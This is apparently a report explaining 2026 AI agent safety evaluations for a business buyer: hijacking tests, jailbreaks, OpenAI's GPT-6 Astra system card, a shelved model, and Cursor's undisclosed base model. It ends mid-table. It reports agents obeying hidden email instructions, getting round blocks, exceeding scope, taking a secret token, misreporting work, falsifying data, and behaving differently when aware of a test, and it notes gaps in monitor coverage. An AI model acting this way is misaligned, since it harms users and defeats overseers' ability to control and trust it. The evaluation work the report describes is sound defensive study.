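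Using a separate set keeps luck out of the result. Suppose each of the 31 attacks truly works 5% of the time, and a tester tries each of them on 20 scenarios. A given attack has about a 7.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.075)³¹ ≈ 0.91

A tester who reported the best attack's score on those same scenarios would usually publish a rate of 15% or more, at least three times the true rate.

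None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI does not state how many scenarios this result covers, so a buyer cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the true hijacking rate. Model developers can also train a model to ignore public attacks, in which case a good score would be weak evidence that the model resists unpublished ones.

CAISI therefore added automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The software searched for attacks suited to each model by testing one candidate after another, and CAISI tracked the success rate of the best attack found so far. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered one attacker task and one route of entry, with five runs, which is enough to rank the models roughly but not to estimate the risk in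 a shop's inbox.

### Why adapted attacks matter more than a fixed list

An earlier experiment shows how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, an open-source set of hijacking scenarios from ETH Zurich. The model was among the best at resisting known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

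The testers wrote the new attacks for AgentDojo's office setting, but the attacks also worked in its travel, banking and workplace chat settings. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the refund company's system.

Attackers can also repeat an attack until it works. CAISI tried five attacker tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, nearly every task would have succeeded. A fifth still failed, which suggests that the agent consistently resisted some attacks, while others eventually succeeded. Repetition matters most when the success rate for a single attempt is low enough to look harmless. If a hidden instruction works on 1% of emails, independently each time, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success.

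The 57% average also combined harms of very different severity, from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The refund company would want a separate rate for unauthorised payments.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way around. A list of old public attacks may therefore be too easy for a newer model, which is one possible reason GLM-5.2 resisted all 31.

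### Tests of safeguards

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with cyber attacks, using 30 requests that each had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests first as written and then with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. For each model, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. CAISI scored the detail of the answers separately from refusals, because a model can comply with a request and still provide nothing useful. Jailbreaking often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

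By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten agentic tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. In each task, the model has to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task and counted how many the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it.

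CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyber attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Any developer would find it hard to separate malicious requests from legitimate ones, because security staff also write exploits to test their own products, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. Ten tasks is also a small sample, and all ten concerned the same component. If GLM-5.2 refused 26% of such requests, it would still accept ten in a row about 5% of the time.

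GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the answers would help someone with bad intentions.

The hijacking results matter more to the refund company than the safeguard results. The company could reduce misuse by its own customers with a filter that rejects anything unrelated to an order, but the filter would not stop a hijacking email disguised as a message about an order. The public has more reason to care about the exploit and biology results, because anyone can download the model.

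### Downloaded weights and hosted services

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It did not test Z.ai's hosted service, and it warns that hosted services may give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A buyer that uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai or another host cannot assume that these figures apply to that service.

The American models had an advantage in the security and safeguard tests because CAISI ran them with the filters their developers provide to the public. CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, because a company that hosts the model itself gets none unless it installs them. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 or rent Opus 4.8, but it cannot show whether GLM-5.2 was trained to refuse less than Opus 4.8.

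A hosted service's filters can account for a model's entire score on a safety benchmark. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where 1.00 is a perfect score, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because their hosted services blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them to remove its refusals. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's refusals only with prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

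### The DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations

CAISI had published much worse results for earlier Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

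A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, so the underlying rates matter. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for one attacker task. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. CAISI tested downloaded weights in this evaluation too.

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested only cyber security and called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI's own earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, so scores from the two publications may not be strictly comparable. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any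 code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in an average of 20.

The institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so real companies should be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

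| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528, 2025 | GLM-5.2, 2026 | Kimi K3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | 12 times more likely than leading US models to obey | No public attack succeeded; ranked between other open-weight and US closed models on adapted attacks | No published result |
| Openly malicious requests | Answered 94% under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak | No published result |
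| Exploit development | No published refusal result | No refusals in ten tasks | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |

The table cannot show how much safer GLM-5.2 is than R1-0528, because the two evaluations used different attacks and different comparison models. The table also leaves out important results. For example, the company could learn from the joint test that K3 is good at breaking into networks, but not whether an email could hijack K3.

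Earlier official evaluations had similar gaps. In November 2025, CAISI published results on capability, censorship and adoption for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, but none on hijacking or safeguards. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also had no results on hijacking or safeguards. About ten weeks later, CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included DeepSeek V4 among the comparison models for hijacking.

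### What a buyer can infer from missing results

A lack of published safety results suggests bad results only if the developer ran the tests and expected customers to care about the results. In that case, a company with good results would have a commercial reason to publish them, so buyers might suspect that a company that publishes none is hiding bad ones.

GLM-5.2 shows that the inference from silence to bad results can fail. In CAISI's test, none of the public attacks hijacked the model. If Z.ai had run the same test and got that result, it could have advertised it. Z.ai reported nothing, and may not have run the test or may have thought that buyers cared more about coding. It also reported nothing on biology questions, where the model would have compared poorly with American models. Before July, a buyer had no way to tell which of the two results was favorable.

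Independent testers have begun to publish more comparisons of this kind. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight Nemotron model from Nvidia. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, so buyers have some reason to be cautious about an untested one. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that open-weight models also differ from one another.

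### Whether safety scores mostly track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on the safety benchmarks then in use tracked models' general capability. If safer models were always the more capable ones, a buyer could choose by capability scores and would not need separate safety results. The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.

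Scores on several benchmarks that researchers used to measure safety correlate strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral judgements, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.68. The paper warns that a developer could use such scores to present a more capable model as a safer one, which it calls safetywashing.

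The choice of metric can produce the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Take one model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, and another that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

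0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The second model gets the better (lower) score because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

Most of the bias benchmarks they examined, however, had low correlations with capability. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. They suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics are more likely to track capability than tests of how it tends to behave, but they advise measuring the correlation for each benchmark rather than relying on this distinction.

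Later studies of behaviour have mostly found weak or inconsistent links between safety and general quality. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take harmful actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between the two. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often against models that did better work, possibly because an agent too weak to carry out its user's plan can't carry out an attacker's either.

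Small samples explain part of the disagreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and scores on misalignment tests for its first 21 models, but only −0.16 after the panel grew to 40. Within individual companies' model families, the correlations averaged close to zero. After adjusting for capability, the study found that a model's developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in misalignment rankings and over half of the variation in jailbreak rankings. If that holds more widely, a developer's safety work matters a good deal, and capability scores do not measure it.

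*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but quite different attack success rates. The Center for AI Safety has built a benchmark of how often agents cheat on their tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates of 11% for Opus 5.5, 39% for the model with the next lowest rate, and 78% for Grok. All of these are strong models, and a buyer could not have predicted the order of their cheating rates from a capability leaderboard.

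### Running the tests oneself

A company that builds on GLM-5.2 could answer some of these questions itself, and there is a good case for expecting it to. Only the refund company, for example, knows its prompt, its payment tool and its customers' mail, so Z.ai could not have tested its agent. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures how much agents' scores fall when something disturbs their interactions. It found that ten models' rankings on one of its two benchmarks were almost unrelated to their rankings on the other, and it concludes that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they will use the model.

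Running the model is cheap. At DeepSeek's list prices for V4 Pro, a test in which the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs about four cents. Putting an upper limit of one in 10,000 on a failure rate takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which would cost about $1,250. Some test scenarios are free, including CAISI's improved version of AgentDojo. Skilled labour costs more. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, and a small company would have to adapt it again to cover refunds.

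The cost of finding a weakness depends on the model. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to test how easily an attacker could get past their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a reliable method would cost $58 for the weakest model and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. FAR.AI found no reliable method for those two, but it calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A company with a budget of $1,000 would have found a way past the weakest model's safeguards but learned little about how well the strongest would resist an attacker with more money.

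Ready-made tests can still find faults that a buyer should know about. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports automated attacks on eight open-weight models, run for Cisco, which found vulnerabilities in all of them. Ubicloud, a cloud vendor, combined public benchmarks for refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy into one score out of 100. It did not credit a model for prompts that a host had blocked, which is sensible if the buyer plans to run the model without that host.

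Ubicloud found that open models matched the leading closed ones on standard benchmarks. CAISI used adapted attacks and found a difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed American models, though the two evaluations tested different things and CAISI tested the American models with their filters on. A company that relied only on public attacks might miss such a difference. To detect it more reliably, the company would need people or software able to devise new attacks, which is specialist work.

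Even a well-funded buyer cannot answer some questions. It cannot tell whether a model resists hidden instructions in general or was merely trained on the attacks in the test, because only Z.ai knows what was in the training data. Few software companies could judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its simulations.

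Leaving all the testing to buyers is also wasteful. If 500 companies each spent $10,000 testing GLM-5.2 with the same public attacks, they would spend $5 million to learn what Z.ai could have found out once and published. With published results, each company would still have to test its own prompts and tools, but it could spend its money on that and would know which models to rule out before it began.

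## GPT-6 Astra: what a published safety report tells a developer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published far more about the model's safety than Z.ai had about GLM-5.2's. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model led its rivals on most of the evaluations in OpenAI's launch table. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser flaws that CAISI also used.

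Astra's ExploitBench score may partly reflect memorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of the flaws tested may have been in Astra's training data. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on an internal version built from more recently disclosed flaws. The newer tasks may also be harder, so the drop does not measure how much Astra had memorised.

Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, then offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations and later to ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against cyber abuse and against unauthorised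 actions by the model. The protections against unauthorised actions matter more to the company that sells the refund agent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the safety evidence in seven claims. Most describe improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but one is that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and Astra's contains less evidence of misbehaviour. The overview has very few test results, so the refund company would have to look for them in the system card, which has 99 figures and 36 tables.

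### Instructions hidden in email

OpenAI used GPT-Red, software that writes attacks, to test Astra's resistance to hijacking. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's methods to train Astra, so this result partly measures resistance to a kind of attack the model was trained on.

Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks from its own contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success implied by OpenAI's own test, independently of the others, the figure would be

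1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.031

or about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably stronger, or its scenarios harder, than OpenAI's.

The test closest to the refund company's business appeared 26 days after the release, in an appendix about another product. On 29 September OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra and read their users' email. In each of 100 runs, OpenAI sent an agent 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks designed to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.02% if every attack were independent. If all the attacks in a run tended to succeed or fail together, the test would in effect have only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 3%.

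In a second version of the test, GPT-Red rewrote an email after seeing how the agent had responded to the previous attempt. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded, but the attacker was again a version of GPT-Red.

Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. OpenAI considers the other known weaknesses acceptable because exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation, and either advanced techniques or a user who has given the agent very broad permission. A shop that told its agent to pay refunds without asking anyone would be closer to that last condition than most users.

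### Acting without permission

OpenAI also put models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and counted "misaligned" outcomes, meaning harmful actions the user had not authorised. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when an agent must stop and ask for approval, such as before a purchase.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
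|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Giving the older model a written policy helped almost as much as replacing it with Astra would have. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, while Astra without a policy had a rate of 6.8%. Switching to Astra would lower the rate by only about three percentage points for a company that already gives its agent clear rules. OpenAI's own products include the policy by default, but a company building its own agent would presumably have to write one.

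The remaining 4.3% comes from tasks that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The rate on a shop's mail should be lower, though 4.3% would be alarming for ordinary refunds. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks alongside these results, so a reader can't work out the margin of error. A cap in the payment software would limit the loss whatever the true rate is.

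Another test measured what a model does when it meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A refund agent might do the same by issuing store credit after the payment system rejects a late claim. When a second model blocked an action and gave an instruction not to try anything similar, Astra never tried to get round the block, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. The tests differ in other ways, but they suggest that a payment system should explain its refusals instead of returning only an error.

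The number of tasks an agent handles in one session may also matter. When OpenAI gave dots a chain of tasks with changing permissions, the agents exceeded their permissions in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI classed none of these violations as severe. Some involved carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, which a refund agent could largely avoid by starting a new session for each email.

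OpenAI's largest test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the flagged runs, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and similar credentials, so the refund company should keep the keys to its payment system out of the agent's reach.

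### False reports of work done

An AI refund agent could tell a shopper that a refund had gone through when the payment had failed. OpenAI tested for similar behaviour with coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final reports, such as claims to have run checks that the model had not run. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's reports misled the user four times as often as Astra's.

In another test, OpenAI set tasks that required a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the model's answer didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. The card first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The appendix on dots gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 50. OpenAI had slightly revised the test between the two results, which shows how much a small revision can change a comparison between the same two models.

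OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such deception. This makes the results more relevant to outside developers, whose agents may not have those instructions either. The refund company could remove much of the risk by generating the message "your refund has been paid" from the payment system's record instead of having the model write it.

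### What the company still would not know

OpenAI's card for Astra discloses little about the model's training data. Its section on data and training describes "diverse datasets", filtered in part to reduce personal information, but names none of them. None of the card's tests measures how often an agent pays the correct refund or makes the same decision when given the same case twice. The card also has no section on when OpenAI will change or retire the model.

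The report does contain one detail that could change the design of the refund agent. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is acting outside the user's instructions, but its coverage depends on which interface the developer's software uses to call the model. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to the Chat Completions interface. In the newer Responses interface, it monitors every request, but some requests carry no lasting identifier, so it cannot connect them into one sequence or pause the conversation. The monitor also runs in parallel with the agent, so a payment could go out before the monitor stops anything. A developer who knew only that Astra came with monitoring might wrongly assume that every agent had the same protection.

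### An outside test with the filters off

In simulations that UK AISI reported on 28 September, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, including the filters that screen for cyber attacks. Discussing an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said the institute turns these filters off to measure a model's underlying capability. Customers get Astra with the filters on, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what they will see. But the filters would not stop an improper refund, because it does not resemble a cyber attack. The refund company can therefore take the result as a warning that Astra may exceed its instructions when a task is difficult.

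OpenAI's own test of a similar tendency ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra specifically for this test, although it did penalise cheating in other training tasks. Both results can be right, because a model may leave one kind of forbidden target alone and go after another. A buyer who saw only one test would be too confident about which model stays within its limits.

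In an earlier round of UK AISI's testing, which OpenAI summarises in the card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The refund company should therefore list what its agent must not do as well as what it may do. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. Eastern Eye reports that in some of the later tests Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of scope.

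Astra often asked for permission in the earlier round (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A shop's email system might send an automatic acknowledgement when the agent asks a clerk to approve a refund. The payment tool should require approval from the clerk rather than let the agent decide whether a reply counts as approval.

### When a model recognises a test

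Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It can make a dangerous model look safe if the model behaves better when it believes it is being tested. It can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI notes that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and that its attacks would be weaker evidence about real behaviour if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated.

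OpenAI looked for signs of test awareness in the chains of thought from its replayed coding tasks. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When it excluded the tasks where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, this only excludes tasks where a model put its awareness into words. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and some are empty, so it may recognise tests without any sign of this in its chain of thought.

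OpenAI also measured how realistic the replays were by showing a model the original run and the simulated one and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time. With a perfect simulation, that figure would be 50%, so the replays were convincing but still distinguishable from real work.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much more awareness in its own scenarios: 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose Astra were really as prone to this as GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test. The share of tests it recognised, a, would have to satisfy

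(1 − a) × 0.36 = 0.0017, so a ≈ 0.995

For awareness alone to explain the whole improvement, Astra would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs as tests, about twice the highest rate at which it mentioned being tested. These figures make that explanation unlikely, unless Astra nearly always recognised the tests and often did not mention it. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, was more cautious. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

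### Comparing one system card with another

A model's developer chooses the tests in its system card and can drop them later. OpenAI retired two older hijacking tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale. The reason is sensible, but a buyer can no longer follow those scores from one model to the next. OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data change.

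Comparing companies is even harder. Gray Swan's public tracker lists a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks for Gemini 4 Argon, against 8.5% for Astra in OpenAI's card. The same firm produced both figures, but a buyer can't conclude that Gemini is safer without knowing that the attacks, tasks and filters were the same.

Filters complicate even OpenAI's own comparisons. Futurum Group found a footnote to OpenAI's launch table saying that some of Anthropic's scores came from Mythos, which runs with fewer safety filters than the publicly available Fable 5.1. This is a fair way to compare the models' capabilities, but a customer choosing between the public products would not get the Mythos model behind those scores.

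Model cards also vary widely in length. A card in the original format fills a page or two, while OpenAI's card for Astra is long enough that a small company could easily miss the email test in the appendix on dots. A short summary for developers, listing the tests that apply to agents with access to money or private data, would help such a company more than a longer card.

Still, the card gives the refund company much more information than it had for GLM-5.2. OpenAI published unfavourable findings, including Apollo's doubts and the fall in monitorability, and it records revisions to the card in a dated log. On 9 September it added that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on health questions after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly.

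### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Safety tests can also determine whether customers get a model at all. OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users about its work.

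The new model was better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a job is done. But the model also carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent that keeps going despite obstacles and still respects its limits. The version OpenAI withdrew would have scored better on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

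Safety scores may not have been the only reason for the decision. OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into outside systems, and it had just paused training of its most capable models. The press reports don't give GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores or the standard it failed to meet, so outsiders can't judge how strict that standard was. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A company that builds on one of those versions would have good reason to repeat its own tests of scope and honesty, even if every capability score had improved.

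### Reasons to withhold some details

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI also withheld the names of products in which Astra had found previously unknown flaws, because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. It has not published its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but it showed them to selected outside experts.

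The refund company benefits from some of this secrecy. If OpenAI published an email that reliably hijacked Astra, criminals could send it to every shop that uses the agent, and the refund company could do little until OpenAI trained the model to resist it or added a filter. Publishing a filter's exact rules would also show attackers how to word a message that gets past it.

However, a developer can use security as an excuse to hide a poor result, and a customer cannot tell whether the security concern is real. Giving outside testers privileged access partly addresses this problem. OpenAI let four private firms see which layer of its safeguards had blocked each of their attacks, and it reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI set those criteria and wrote the public account of the results.

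Security is a much better reason to withhold methods of attack than to withhold success rates and test conditions. A developer can use a failure rate to decide whether a person must approve each payment, but an attacker learns little from it, except perhaps which model to try first. OpenAI could state how many tasks its 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions is based on without making Astra any easier to attack.

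## Cursor's Composer 2: a product whose base model was not disclosed

OpenAI's card for Astra describes the model that OpenAI's customers get. Some companies instead sell a model they made by further training another developer's model, and safety tests of the original may not apply to the result. In March 2026, the company behind Cursor launched Composer 2 without telling customers that it was built this way.

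Cursor is a code editor with AI agents that write, run and test software. Its maker, Anysphere, had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers at the time, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Programmers at the company that sells the refund agent might well use Cursor to write the payment tool, though the company would not use a coding model to answer shoppers.

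### The launch and the discovery

People had wondered about the origin of Cursor's models before. When the first Composer came out in October 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that Cursor's description left out whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight one. A Cursor researcher, Sasha Rush, answered questions online, but Willison found him evasive on this point.

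Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and set its price at a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. The post listed higher scores than the previous Composer's on three benchmarks. It credited the gains to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on a large body of text or code, but it did not name the existing model.

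Within hours, a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy server on his own machine and read the identifier of the model Cursor was calling, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stood for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. VentureBeat reports that the previous Composer had blocked this kind of interception and that Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too, so Fynn's discovery depended on an oversight.

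Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the base model within hours. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promised to name the base of the next model. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

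Cursor then published the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training in detail. Rush introduced the report in *A technical report on Composer 2* and named Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor later added a mention of the report to its launch post, but the text of the post still does not name Kimi.

Cursor kept Sanger's promise. *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Kimi K2.5 as the base of that model too, and describes some of the ways the model cheated during training. However, *The Batch*'s article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

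The question of the base model may matter less for Cursor's later models. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training its next model from scratch. On 30 November the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Cursor's defence

Robinson argued that Composer 2 was largely Cursor's own work. In remarks reported by eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), he said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's training. He also said that this training made the model's benchmark results different from Kimi's.

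The scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* partly support him:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's test | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
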